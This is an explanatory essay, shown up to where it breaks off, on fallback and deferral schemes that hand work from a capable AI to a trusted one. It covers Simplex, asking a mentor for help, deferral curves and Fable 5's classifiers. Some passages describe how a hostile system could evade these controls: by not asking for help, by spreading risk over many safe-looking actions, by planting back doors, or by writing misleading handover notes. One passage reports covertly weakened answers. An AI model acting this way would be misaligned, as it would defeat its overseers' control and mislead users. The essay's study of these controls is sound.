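Consensus sampling loses the capable model's best work because it returns only what the trusted model might have written. Engineers who build aircraft and robots use a less restrictive arrangement, in which the backup only has to prevent an accident and doesn't need to be able to do the job.

In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a tight turn over Arizona, and his F-16 dropped from 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system, which could not have flown his training mission, calculated that the plane was about to hit the ground, levelled its wings and pulled it up. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2022) use this rescue in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* to introduce run-time assurance, their term for mechanisms that check a controller's commands during operation and replace the unsafe ones.

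The best-known design of this kind is the Simplex architecture, which *Neural Simplex Architecture* (Phan, Grosu and colleagues, 2019) describes as having three parts. An advanced controller performs well, but nobody has proved it safe. A baseline controller is simpler, and engineers have verified that it is safe. A decision module, also verified, lets the advanced controller act until its next command could put the system in a state where the baseline controller might not be able to keep it safe.

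The recoverable region is the set of states from which the baseline controller can always keep the system safe. For example, suppose a rover's baseline controller only brakes, as hard as possible. At speed v and maximum deceleration a, the rover's stopping distance is v²/(2a). At 10 metres per second, with a maximum deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, that is 10 metres. The recoverable region is then the set of states where the nearest obstacle is further away than the rover's stopping distance.

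The decision module has to look one step ahead. Suppose the module checks the rover every half second, and the rover is 12 metres from a wall and needs 10 metres to stop. If it continues at the same speed, it will be 7 metres from the wall at the next check, which is too close to stop. The module therefore has to hand control to the brakes now, although nothing has gone wrong yet.

Hobbs and colleagues make the same point with a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything, but it is no longer safe. A rule that triggers the handover only after visible harm would trigger it too late.

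Phan and colleagues define the recoverable region as a set of safe states that the system never leaves while the baseline controller is in control. The decision module accepts only commands that keep the system in this region. Otherwise the baseline controller acts, which also keeps the system there. A system that starts in the region therefore never reaches an unsafe state.

This argument doesn't depend on how the advanced controller works or what it is trying to do. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers can therefore replace the advanced controller without repeating the proof. That would greatly help a firm that upgrades its capable system every few months, since a learned router might need new data each time. The capable system also keeps its full advantage over the weaker one as long as it stays in the recoverable region.

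The proof depends on an accurate model of the physical system. If the ground is icy and the rover can decelerate at only 2.5 metres per second squared, it needs 20 metres to stop, and the module will switch much too late. Engineers can allow for a range of conditions, but a wider range shrinks the recoverable region, so the advanced controller acts less often.

### Switching back, and backups nobody has verified

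In the original Simplex design, the baseline controller keeps control permanently once it takes over, so a single near miss would end the rover's mission. Phan and colleagues add a rule for switching back. The decision module can simulate the advanced controller for a number of steps and return control only if no new switch would be needed in that time, or it can wait until the system is a set distance inside the boundary. Both conditions are stricter than being safe at the moment, which prevents control from switching back and forth repeatedly. A poor choice of waiting time may reduce performance, but it cannot make the system unsafe, because the module still checks every command.

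They also retrain the advanced controller, a neural network, while the baseline controller is in charge. The network keeps proposing commands, which are not carried out, and training penalises those that would have taken the system out of the recoverable region. In a pendulum-balancing test, they compared this with training the network on the baseline controller's safe commands. After a million training steps, they ran the networks from 1,000 starting positions. Networks trained on the safe commands proposed an unrecoverable command in every run, while those trained with penalties never did.

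*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows how to avoid verifying the baseline controller, which can be difficult. The decision module always holds a backup plan that it has already checked, such as steering an autonomous car to the side of the road and stopping. At each step, the advanced controller proposes a command, and the baseline controller proposes a plan that starts with that command and ends somewhere the system can stay safely forever. If the module confirms in time that the plan is safe, it carries out the first command and stores the rest as the new backup. Otherwise, it follows the old backup.

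The system starts with a safe plan and replaces it only with another safe plan, so it stays safe even if both controllers are faulty. Mehmood and colleagues also prove that the advanced controller stays in charge if its commands are always recoverable and the other two parts work perfectly. This second result matters because a module that rejected every new plan would also be safe. In a simulation, neural networks steering F-16s across a circle caused a collision when they had direct control. With the checks in place, 15 aircraft crossed while staying 1,500 feet apart.

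In this version, safety depends less on the backup controller and more on the checker and its model of the world. If a firm could check every plan from its older AI system before using the plan, it might need to trust that system much less.

### Why language-model tasks lack a known recoverable region

Engineers can measure the rover's position and speed, calculate what braking will do, and define exactly what counts as a crash. They can't do the same for a coding agent. A program with a well-hidden back door looks the same as one without, so a decision module cannot tell the two states apart. Nobody has equations for what a customer will do after reading an email from the agent. The unsafe states are also hard to list, because they depend on what people value and on how attackers might use what the agent produces.

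*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt such methods to language-model agents, whose failures come from faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware or explicit logic errors. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose putting Simplex around large models, but in vehicles and drones, where the safe controller can brake, hover or abort a landing. They think safety is difficult even to specify for many open-ended tasks. They also warn that a switching threshold chosen by testing is not a formal guarantee. A firm could copy Simplex's design by setting its module to switch whenever a monitor's risk score passes 0.8, but it would not have the proof that Simplex relies on.

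Some agents work in settings simple enough to come closer to such a guarantee. *DART* (2026) studies recovery for agents that run on an explicit list of states, actions and permitted steps between states. An agent asked to improve a company's software has no such list, but one that handles refunds might move from "request received" to "identity checked" to "refund sent", and its designers could say in advance which of these steps it can reverse.

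Engineers can also make more of an agent's actions reversible. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes several systems for doing so. Planarian saves a copy of the local files and records a compensating action for each change made elsewhere, such as cancelling an order. It can reverse those outside changes only if a compensating action exists and succeeds. Cordon holds back outgoing effects until they pass a check. The paper also distinguishes reversibility from permission. An agent may be fully authorised to email a customer's records to an outside company, but nobody can undo the disclosure.

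With these tools, the software firm could use a partial version of Simplex. The capable system could work freely on a copy of the code, where the last saved version can always be restored, and control would pass to the trusted system before anything left the copy. The backup inside the copy would be a plain restore procedure, which is easier to verify than an older language model. But the restore procedure wouldn't help with the hard decision of whether to release the finished code.

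### Asking for help when mistakes are permanent

If nobody can calculate the point past which recovery is impossible, the capable system can instead hand over control in any situation that is too unlike earlier ones. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) analyses an agent that handles a long series of cases and can ask a mentor what to do in any of them. The mentor is meant to be human, such as a doctor who supervises AI doctors, but the mathematics would also apply to a trusted AI system.

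They define a catastrophe as any harm that is impossible to repair. Each action has some chance of avoiding one, and multiplying these chances gives the agent's chance of getting through all T cases safely. The agent's regret is how far this falls short of the mentor's:

**regret = mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe − agent's chance**

The total regret should approach zero as T grows. This is much stricter than the usual goal in learning theory, which only requires the average regret per case to approach zero, so an agent can make any number of serious mistakes as long as they become rare enough.

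Their guarantee needs several assumptions:

- The mentor follows a fixed policy.
- If an action is the mentor's choice in one case, using it in a similar case adds a risk of at most L times the distance between the cases. They call this local generalization.
- The agent never sees how risky an action was, and learns only from the mentor's answers.
- The agent has a set of possible policies that includes the mentor's.

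Local generalization is the most important of these. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray probably carry similar risks of cancer, so advice about one is useful for the other. If the risk jumped at exactly 3 mm, Plaut and colleagues would say that a good description should not treat the two spots as similar. This answer is reasonable for X-rays but may be hard to apply to code, where changing one character can open a security hole.

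### When asking rarely is not enough

Plaut and colleagues' first result is negative, even assuming local generalization. They prove that if an agent asks its mentor for help in a shrinking share of cases, its worst-case regret approaches 1, which means the agent would almost certainly cause a catastrophe where the mentor would have been perfectly safe.

The proof divides the possible cases into many small sections, each with its own safe action. Asking about one section gives no information about the others, so the agent has to guess in any section where it has never asked. Each wrong guess adds only a little risk, but the agent makes many guesses. Suppose a million cases are spread evenly over 10,000 sections, and the agent has asked in only 1,000 of those sections. If L is 1, a wrong guess adds a risk of 1 in 40,000 on average, and half of the guesses are wrong. The agent's chance of getting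 through all million cases safely is then about 1 in 77,000.

The positive result requires a simpler set of policies. If an agent could learn the mentor's policy in an ordinary setting, where mistakes are not permanent, it can also learn to avoid catastrophe by asking for help. (The technical condition is a limit on how complicated the set is. One version of it also requires that the cases are not too concentrated in one place.)

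A standard learning algorithm proposes the agent's actions and occasionally asks the mentor at random, which limits how often the proposals are wrong. The agent also asks whenever the mentor has not chosen the proposed action in a similar case before, which limits how much risk a wrong proposal can add. The total added risk is at most the number of wrong proposals multiplied by the most risk that one can add. Plaut and colleagues show that this product approaches zero, as does the share of cases in which the agent asks.

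Both can fall very slowly. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves a version in which the share of cases where the agent asks is at most about T^(−1/(2n+2)), ignoring constants, where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a case.

| Dimensions (n) | Share of a million cases where the agent asks | Increase in cases needed to halve that share |
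|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 16 times |
| 10 | 53% | 4 million times |
| 100 | 93% | 2^202 times |

These are upper limits, and an agent might ask far less often in practice. But describing a request to a coding agent would probably take many more than ten dimensions, so the theorem gives the firm little assurance that its trusted system would ever be consulted less often.

The 2025 paper also covers agents that need to do useful work. It starts from a problem called "Heaven or Hell", in which one action leads to high rewards forever and the other to low rewards forever. Without help, an agent cannot tell which action is which, and it gets only one attempt. Some earlier work avoids this difficulty by judging the agent only on the situations it reaches, so an agent that has ended up in Hell counts as doing as well as possible. Plaut and colleagues instead compare the agent with a mentor that started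 from the same place and followed its own path. They prove that the agent's average reward approaches the mentor's, while the share of cases in which it asks for help approaches zero.

The guarantee is only that the agent will do nearly as well as the mentor, which limits what the firm could gain. If the mentor is the weaker system, the agent may never use the abilities that made it worth having. An earlier result by Kosoy shows that an agent can approach the best possible reward even with an imperfect mentor, provided the mentor takes only safe actions and sometimes takes the best one. But it assumes that there are finitely many possible situations and that the agent starts with a finite list of hypotheses about the world.

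The agent in these proofs also asks for help whenever the algorithm requires it. A misaligned system might not, so the firm would need a separate component to measure how unfamiliar each case is. Even that would not restore the guarantee, because the limit on the number of errors assumes an honest learner. The component would limit only the risk from each action, whichever system proposes it. If each familiar-looking action could add a risk of up to 0.1%, a hostile system could take 1,000 of them and raise the chance of catastrophe to as much as 63%.

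### What each method needs from the trusted system

| | Consensus sampling | Simplex | Asking a mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the trusted system must do | Rarely produce harmful outputs | Keep the system safe from any recoverable state | Almost never cause a catastrophe |
| What else the firm needs | Both models' output probabilities | A way to measure the current state, and an accurate model of what actions do | A measure of how similar two cases are, and a learnable set of policies |
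| What the capable system can add | Better choices among outputs the trusted model might produce | Anything within the recoverable region | Nothing that the guarantee covers |
| Is the guarantee valid if the capable system is hostile? | Yes | Yes | No |

Simplex requires the least ability from the trusted system and gives the capable system the most freedom, but it also requires the most knowledge about the task, which is mostly missing for language-model work. Consensus sampling requires almost no knowledge of the task, but the firm loses every output that the trusted model could not have written.

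The trusted system's faults limit all three guarantees. With 20 rounds of consensus sampling, a trusted model that causes harm once in a million requests limits the risk of harm to 1 in 50,000. If the model actually causes harm once in 10,000 requests, the limit is 1 in 500. Even an agent with no regret would be only as safe as the mentor it asks for help. Plaut and colleagues say it may be better to avoid an application if it has no mentor who is almost always safe.

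The firm therefore needs strong evidence about its trusted system. In the earlier example, the acceptable excess risk at a harm cost of 1,000 was 1 in 5,000. Twenty rounds of consensus sampling can guarantee a risk that low only if the trusted model's own risk is below 1 in 100,000. Showing this with 95% confidence by testing alone would take about 300,000 cases without a single harm. For hidden back doors, evidence that the trusted model can't design one is more promising. But a model that weak also can't write much of what the firm wanted from the capable system, so consensus sampling will abstain more often or return simpler work.

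## What handing over costs in capability

A backup that never causes harm is of little use if it can't do the work, so the firm needs to know how much capability it loses by handing over. The loss depends on how often the firm hands over control and how much worse the backup does on those requests. Many handovers also turn out to be unnecessary.

### Deferral curves

A deferral curve plots the pair's performance against the deferral rate. At 0% the capable system does everything, and at 100% the trusted system does. In the earlier example with 10,000 requests, the curve starts at 9,000 completed tasks and ends at 7,000.

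The usual baseline is a router that picks requests at random. Its results lie on a straight line between the two models' results, so handing over a random 5% of requests loses 5% of the gap, or 100 tasks. When a weak model passes hard cases to a strong one, a router is worth having only if its curve is above this line.

A router that selects risky requests can fall below the line for random routing and still be good. If the trusted system can complete only 10% of the 500 risky requests, handing them over leaves 8,600 completed tasks, while handing over 500 requests at random leaves 8,885. Random routing therefore scores higher on the curve, although it avoids far less harm. This may be common, because the skills that make a system dangerous in a field often also make it useful there.

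We therefore also need to know how much work the firm gives up for each harm it avoids. The table uses the earlier, simpler case, where the trusted system's completion rate is 20 points lower on all tasks.

| Requests handed over | Tasks lost | Harms avoided | Tasks lost per harm avoided |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 500 risky ones | 100 | 0.8 | 125 |
| 500 at random | 100 | 0.05 | 2,000 |
| 500 ordinary ones | 100 | 0.01 | 9,500 |
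| All 10,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 2,000 |

If the firm looks only at the average loss per harm avoided, it can hand over too many requests. Suppose it hands over the 500 risky requests and 500 ordinary ones. It loses about 250 tasks per harm avoided, which seems reasonable if one harm counts as much as 1,000 tasks. But nearly all the benefit comes from the risky requests, so it should have kept the ordinary ones with the capable system.

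False alarms can easily outnumber necessary handovers. Suppose one request in 10,000 comes from an attacker, and a classifier catches every attack but also flags 4% of honest requests. It will flag about 401 requests in 10,000, of which 400 are honest, so honest users will bear almost all the loss in capability.

### Fable 5's safety margin

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with classifiers that sent requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to Claude Opus 4.8, along with suspected distillation (using a model's answers to train a competing one). Anthropic said in its launch announcement that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average.

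Many of these fallbacks were false alarms that the company expected. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the classifiers block harmful requests, ambiguous ones, and a "safety margin" of requests that are probably harmless. With this margin, a harmful request that looks somewhat safer than it is will still trigger the classifier. The margin also limits the damage from jailbreaks, because many of them unblock only one narrow behaviour, and the attacker gains little if that behaviour is inside the margin. Anthropic set a much larger margin for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

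Whether a wider margin is worthwhile depends on how bad a harm is compared with a lost task. Suppose the firm's classifier can't pick out the 500 risky requests exactly. On its strict setting, it flags 500 requests, of which 400 are risky. On a looser setting, it flags 1,500, of which 490 are risky. The extra 1,000 flags lose 200 tasks and avoid about 0.16 harms, which is roughly 1,200 tasks lost per harm avoided. The firm should choose the looser setting if one harm counts as much as 2,000 lost tasks, but not if it counts as much as 1,000.

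Anthropic judged that misuse of Fable 5 in biology could be catastrophic, so it launched the model with almost all biology queries blocked. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says the alternative was to delay general release by weeks or months. Biologists lost most of what an unrestricted Fable 5 would have offered in their field, but they were no worse off than they would have been under a delay, and everyone else got the model sooner.

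In August, Anthropic narrowed the biology classifier. Its staff rewrote the rules for what it should flag, consulted experts inside and outside the company, and retrained it on new data based on those rules. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85%. If the new classifier is correct to let those requests through, at least that share of the earlier fallbacks were false alarms.

The update mainly helps with everyday health questions, education and clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to a weaker model, now Opus 5, and some of these come from honest researchers. Better classifiers may not help them much, because the same request can serve legitimate research or harm. Scientists developed the blood-pressure drug captopril, for example, by isolating toxic components of snake venom. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier still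 "generally" triggers on harmful and dual-use research content, which is weaker evidence than a published miss rate would be. The 85% figure therefore measures the capability users regained, but not any added risk.

### A costlier cybersecurity classifier

The cybersecurity safeguards became stricter over the same summer. Researchers at Amazon found a way to get Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of their report, the US government imposed export controls on 12 June, and Anthropic suspended access for everyone. Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Anthropic acknowledged that the classifier also flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging.

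It is unclear how much harm this avoids. According to Anthropic's own tests, Opus 4.8, which receives the blocked requests, could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 therefore seem about equally dangerous for this behaviour, so switching gains nothing under the harm rule. The stricter classifier might still be worthwhile if it stops related requests that only Fable 5 could fulfil, but each false alarm in ordinary debugging gives up some of Fable 5's advantage at coding.

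A wider margin doesn't always mean more false alarms. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, says the company chose a wider margin for cybersecurity because the model was better at it. Yet the updated safeguards produced fewer false alarms than Fable 5's had at launch, and they let all users search source code for vulnerabilities. Moving a classifier's threshold trades missed attacks against false alarms, but a better classifier can reduce both.

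Fable 5.2, released in November, keeps the same basic arrangement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* says that in most Claude applications, flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology requests go to Opus 5. Developers who connect their own software to the model through Anthropic's API have to set up the fallback themselves. Security teams and life scientists can apply for verified access with fewer restrictions.

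### When one flag affects many answers

Opus, the weaker model, stays selected after a switch, so it can answer a much larger share of requests than the classifier flags. Anthropic warns that switching back to Fable 5 may trigger another fallback if the flagged request is still in the conversation.

Suppose each message has a 1% chance of triggering a false alarm that switches the conversation to the weaker model, and the user never switches back. In a conversation of 20 messages, the weaker model will answer about 10% of them on average, ten times the flag rate. Returning to the stronger model automatically once the flagged topic has passed would help in long conversations, but an attacker could then use the harmless parts to prepare for the next attempt.

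Handing over also costs the user money, because Anthropic charges separately for the Opus answer. If a biology classifier blocks a request before Fable 5 produces any output, the user pays for the blocked request too. Anthropic says this charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on its safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with the fewest false positives.

### What independent tests found

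The figure of under 5% of sessions is an average over all users, and some kinds of work trigger far more fallbacks. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the AI newsletter The Batch, collected results from several organisations that tested Fable 5 at launch. Artificial Analysis saw fallbacks on roughly 8% of the tasks in its Intelligence Index, most of them science questions. The model refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, and about 35% of the tasks on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long assignments. Vals AI, another testing company, reported that the model refused nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions.

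The testers also had to decide whether to score the model alone or with its fallback. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, automatically sent flagged prompts to Opus 4.8 and recorded the switch in a separate log entry, not in the answer. Through the API, the same prompts produced a refusal unless the tester had enabled a fallback. Artificial Analysis included the Opus answers in its scores, while Vals AI published one set of scores that included them and another that counted each refusal as a failure.

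Counting Opus 4.8's answers made little difference to Fable 5's score on Vals AI's overall index, which was 75.14% with them and 74.92% without. The difference was much larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, where Fable 5 ranked second with them (93.18%) and 94th without (55.56%). Fable 5 must have refused at least 37.6% of the GPQA questions, and Opus 4.8 answered most of those correctly.

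The score with fallback is high because Opus 4.8 is already very good at these questions. Switching could lose more capability in other work, since a working biologist may have problems that Fable 5 could solve and Opus 4.8 could not.

Agents' Last Exam gives one rough point on a deferral curve. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did by itself. The pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards switched to Opus 4.8, and 22.0% overall. Opus 4.8 working alone passed 15.8%. The first three rates imply that about 15% of tasks were switched, which is hard to reconcile with the reported 35%. If the true share was 15%, and Fable 5 would have passed 22.8% of all tasks without safeguards, switching a random 15% to Opus 4.8 would have given an overall rate of about 21.7%. The safeguards did slightly better, although the difference could easily be chance.

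The assumption about Fable 5 is plausible because the switched tasks do not seem to have been unusually hard. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 passed 23.8% of the tasks that Fable 5 did by itself and 24.0% of the full set. But outsiders couldn't test the assumption directly. That would have required Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, which Anthropic offered only to selected partners.

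Anthropic has since published a direct comparison for the newer models. On Terminal-Bench-Science, a test of scientific research by AI agents, Fable 5.2 scored 74.6% with its safeguards on, and Mythos 5.2 scored 75.3%, so the safeguards lowered the score very little on that test. For cybersecurity and protein design, where the classifiers should trigger most often, Anthropic reports scores on the same page for Mythos 5.2 but none for Fable 5.2.

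### Refusing instead of switching

When a false alarm leads to a refusal, the user loses the whole task. In the firm's example, a refusal loses 0.9 completed tasks per false alarm, while a fallback loses 0.2 because the trusted system still completes 70% of the tasks it receives. The firm could therefore tolerate 4.5 times as many false alarms with a fallback as with refusals, for the same amount of lost work.

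OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes automated monitoring of its specialist cybersecurity models in the current API. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access, and requests return an error. For customers whose data OpenAI does not retain, the system can also block individual requests, sometimes partway through an answer. The page doesn't mention switching to a weaker model, but it says different safeguards apply in Codex, OpenAI's coding product.

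A suspension can block much more work than the request that caused it. A customer who wants access back before the seven-day period ends has to contact support. If a company hasn't given each user a separate identifier, one user's activity can cut off the whole organisation. If it has, OpenAI may suspend only that user, after a human review and warnings. Suspensions make repeated attacks harder, which switching models alone doesn't do, but an innocent company could lose a week of work.

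Both companies check who their users are to try to reduce the capability that honest specialists lose. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced such a programme in February alongside GPT-5.3-Codex, which classifiers monitored for suspicious activity. A request such as OpenAI's example, "find vulnerabilities in my code", could come from a defender or an attacker, so information about the user can make the decision more accurate. The programme now has two levels, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red, and Red requires separate approval. OpenAI also tells developers to check each sensitive action that an agent proposes, because approving a user doesn't make every action acceptable.

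### Weakening answers in secret

The most disputed of Fable 5's original safeguards was meant to weaken the model's answers instead of handing over control. It covered requests to help build frontier language models, such as work on the infrastructure for training them. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the original system card, which said that Fable 5 would keep answering but that Anthropic would limit its effectiveness without telling the user. The possible methods included changing the prompt, steering the model's internal activations and making small adjustments to its weights.

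Anthropic restricted these requests because it worried about speeding up other developers who might build equally dangerous systems with weaker safeguards. It kept the restriction secret mainly so that it could launch sooner. *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) quotes the company's explanation that visible safeguards take time to make robust because people can probe them. The company said it could target invisible ones more narrowly, with very few false positives. *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports the company's estimate that the restriction would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

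Critics objected that users could no longer rely on the answers. The *Interconnects* essay called a model that secretly becomes less intelligent "categorically misaligned AI". Jeremy Howard of the research group Fast AI complained that Anthropic would still use its best model for frontier research while sabotaging others who tried to do the same. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser, said the policy strengthened the argument that companies use AI safety to justify monopolistic behaviour.

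Secrecy does harm beyond the small share of traffic affected. A researcher who gets a poor answer can't tell whether the model failed or Anthropic weakened it, so the other 99.97% of answers also become less dependable. The researcher can't report a false alarm either, so Anthropic loses one way to find its mistakes. A bug in weakened training code could also go unnoticed for longer than a refusal would.

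Anthropic reversed the policy within about a day of the launch and apologised for making "the wrong tradeoff". Flagged requests would now fall back visibly to Opus 4.8, and the API would give a reason for each refusal. A spokesperson warned that users might see more false positives while the company refined its classifiers. The revised system card lists the change (Anthropic, 2026). A visible fallback lets an attacker learn which wording gets through, but it also lets an honest user rephrase the request, apply for access or use another model.

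### A less dangerous model may not have better aims

Anthropic and OpenAI designed these safeguards to stop misuse, so the receiving model only has to be less useful to an attacker. In Anthropic's automated tests at launch, Mythos 5 misbehaved about as often as Opus 4.8, and the company expected the same of Fable 5. Switching to Opus 4.8 therefore had no clear benefit as a protection against misalignment.

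With Fable 5.1, whether the receiving model is better aligned may even depend on the topic. The system card reports slightly more misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5.1 than in Opus 5, which receives the biology requests, but less than in Mythos 5. Since Mythos 5 was roughly comparable to Opus 4.8, which receives flagged cybersecurity requests, Opus 4.8 may be slightly worse aligned than Mythos 5.1. These differences are small and come from separate assessments, so they show little more than that alignment didn't determine which model receives the requests.

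The classifiers also look for dangerous topics, which is reasonable when the danger comes from the user. But a misaligned coding agent could plant a back door in a payroll program, which no cybersecurity classifier would flag. If the firm extended the fallback to every request where the agent could do that, it would hand over most of its programming work. A false-alarm rate from biology would be little help in estimating how much capability it lost.

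### Taking over a half-finished job

The cost of a handover also depends on what the weaker system inherits, which may include notes and plans that are out of date.

Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Delegation Danger Band*, tested how well small language models handle such notes. In one task, a model has to find the category with the highest spending. The evidence lists groceries of $40 and $30, and restaurant bills of $50, $25 and $40, so the answer is dining. A correct note says that dining is highest, while a stale note says that groceries are, which was true before the later restaurant bills arrived. The model can always work out the answer from the evidence.

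The experiment compared three conditions. In a fresh start, the model sees only the evidence. A curated handover adds the correct note, and a full handover adds the correct note and up to 32 copies of the stale note. The table gives approximate accuracy for four sizes of Qwen3, in billions of parameters, on two kinds of task, each with four possible answers.

| Model size | Fresh start | Curated handover | Full handover with 32 stale copies |
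|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 53% | 82% | 53% |
| 1.7 billion | 66% | 97% | 47% |
| 4 billion | 82% | 100% | 97% |
| 8 billion | 85% | 100% | 98% |

The model with 1.7 billion parameters was 19 points less accurate with the full handover than with no notes. The correct note raised its accuracy by 31 points, but the stale copies lowered it by 50. The stale copies also misled the smallest model, but its accuracy fell less because it was lower to begin with. The two larger models compared the notes and nearly always followed the correct one. Averaged over all four models, accuracy was 21 points higher with the curated handover than with the full one.

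Further tests showed that the content of the stale notes caused the damage. Neutral text of the same length did no harm, and neither did 32 copies of the right answer. The position of the notes mattered too. The 1.7-billion-parameter model lost 15 points when the notes came last, but it did 14 points better than a fresh start when they came first. Letting the model reason before answering didn't solve the problem.

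The larger models were robust only because they also had the correct note. When Hu and Ramachandran removed the correct note but left the evidence and the copies of the stale note, the 8-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 84% to 6%. All four models followed the stale note most of the time, although the evidence they had contradicted it.

These results may not carry over to a switch from Fable 5 to an Opus model. The models tested were tiny by comparison, and repeating one mistake 32 times is an extreme test. On two existing sets of multi-step reasoning questions, no model did significantly worse with the full handover than with a fresh start, although the curated handover was 7 to 10 points better than the full one. Hu and Ramachandran also ran a live test, in which a model wrote its own stale and corrected notes and passed them to a second copy of itself. The 1.7-billion-parameter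 model lost 43 points, but the test didn't include a strong model handing over to a weaker one. On Agents' Last Exam, where a strong model did hand over to a weaker one, the switched tasks had a slightly higher pass rate than Opus 4.8 working alone, so there is no sign that inheriting Fable 5's work did much damage there.

A simple rule based on the receiver's ability also failed to generalise. Hu and Ramachandran gave a fresh start to models below a certain accuracy and the full history to the rest. Compared with always passing on the full history, this gained 5 points on the original tasks but lost 5 points on one of the other question sets. They recommend curated handovers instead, but they tested an idealised version in which they already knew which note was correct.

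In practice, somebody has to do that selection, and the capable system is a poor choice if the firm handed over control because it stopped trusting that system. It could write deliberately misleading notes and include no correct ones. The firm could instead give the trusted system the original request and a copy of the files from before the capable system changed them. This protects against bad notes but also discards good ones, which raised accuracy by 15 to 31 points in the original tasks.

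## Why deferral rules fail when conditions change

A firm fits its deferral rule to past cases and applies it to future ones. When future cases differ from past ones (distribution shift), the consistency proofs no longer apply, and the rule can perform badly even if it was once the best available.

### Four kinds of change

A deferral rule can fail because the requests change. A router learns from labelled cases, so it has little evidence about requests unlike any of them and may send them to the wrong system. This could happen if the firm's customers began to ask for medical-device software and the firm had never labelled such a request. A change only in the proportions of familiar requests is less serious. If risky requests doubled from 5% to 10% of the firm's traffic, a router that recognised them would still send each one to the right system, although it would hand over twice as many.

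Deferral rules also assume that the capable system's chances of success and harm on a given request stay the same, which a change to that system can break. In the 10,000-request example, with one harm counted as 1,000 tasks, the router sends ordinary requests to the capable system because their risk is only 1 in 47,500. Suppose an upgrade raises the completion rate to 95% but also raises that risk to 1 in 3,000. The threshold for handing over is now 1 in 4,000, which the new risk exceeds, so the trusted system should take the ordinary requests too. A router fitted to the old system would still send them to the capable system, losing the equivalent of about 790 tasks.

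The rule makes the same assumption about the trusted system, which in the example never causes harm. If its chance of causing harm rose above 1 in 1,429 on each of the 500 risky requests, the expected harm would outweigh the value of the 70% it completes, and the firm would do better to refuse those requests.

Finally, the rule assumes that nobody chooses requests to exploit the router. If someone looks for requests where the rule fails, its average performance on past cases poorly predicts how it will do on those requests.

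### Eye images with added noise

A rule based on a model's uncertainty might hold up better than a learned one when conditions change, because it doesn't learn from examples which cases to hand over. In *Is Uncertainty Quantification a Viable Alternative to Learned Deferral?*, Wundram and Baumgartner (2025) tested this idea on 101,442 photographs of the back of the eye, about 3% of which showed glaucoma. They compared two learned methods with five uncertainty methods. One learned method trained the classifier and the deferral option together, using a loss that Mao, Mohri and Zhong had proved Bayes-consistent and realizable-consistent. The other, a two-stage method, trained a small network on the outputs of several already trained classifiers. The uncertainty methods handed over an image whenever a score passed a threshold. The simplest score was how close the model's probability was to 50%,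 and the others measured how much the answer varied between versions of the model.

The researchers measured accuracy on the images each model kept, giving equal weight to healthy eyes and eyes with glaucoma. If a method hands over the right images, this figure should rise with the deferral rate.

The learned methods had trouble even on ordinary test images. Their accuracy rose at first, then began to fall at a deferral rate of about 15% for one and 40% for the other. Slight changes in the cost setting caused large changes in the deferral rate, and each new setting required training another model. The two-stage method also learned the shortcut of handing over mostly images of eyes with glaucoma, whether or not the classifier would have got them right. Three of the uncertainty methods improved with more deferrals, as they should, but MC Dropout got steadily worse. A small change to the uncertainty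 methods' thresholds sometimes made them hand over every image.

Wundram and Baumgartner then added blur or noise to the test images. Blur made little difference. Under noise, the two-stage method's accuracy on the images it kept fell at every deferral rate, which means it consistently handed over images the model had gotten right. With the other learned method, lowering the penalty for deferring sometimes led to fewer deferrals. Only two of the five uncertainty methods still worked as expected under noise, and one of them produced scores so small that choosing a threshold would be impractical. The best was SWAG, which samples variants of a network from a distribution fitted to its weights during training.

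This result is fair evidence that a consistency proof doesn't protect a router from distribution shift, but weaker evidence that uncertainty methods protect it. It covers two learned methods and one dataset. Half of each score depended on the roughly 300 eyes with glaucoma in a test set of about 10,000 images, and on fewer as the models deferred more of those cases.

The researchers also tested the models on photographs from a camera not represented in the training data, but none classified them well enough for a meaningful comparison of deferral methods.

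### Handing over everything unfamiliar

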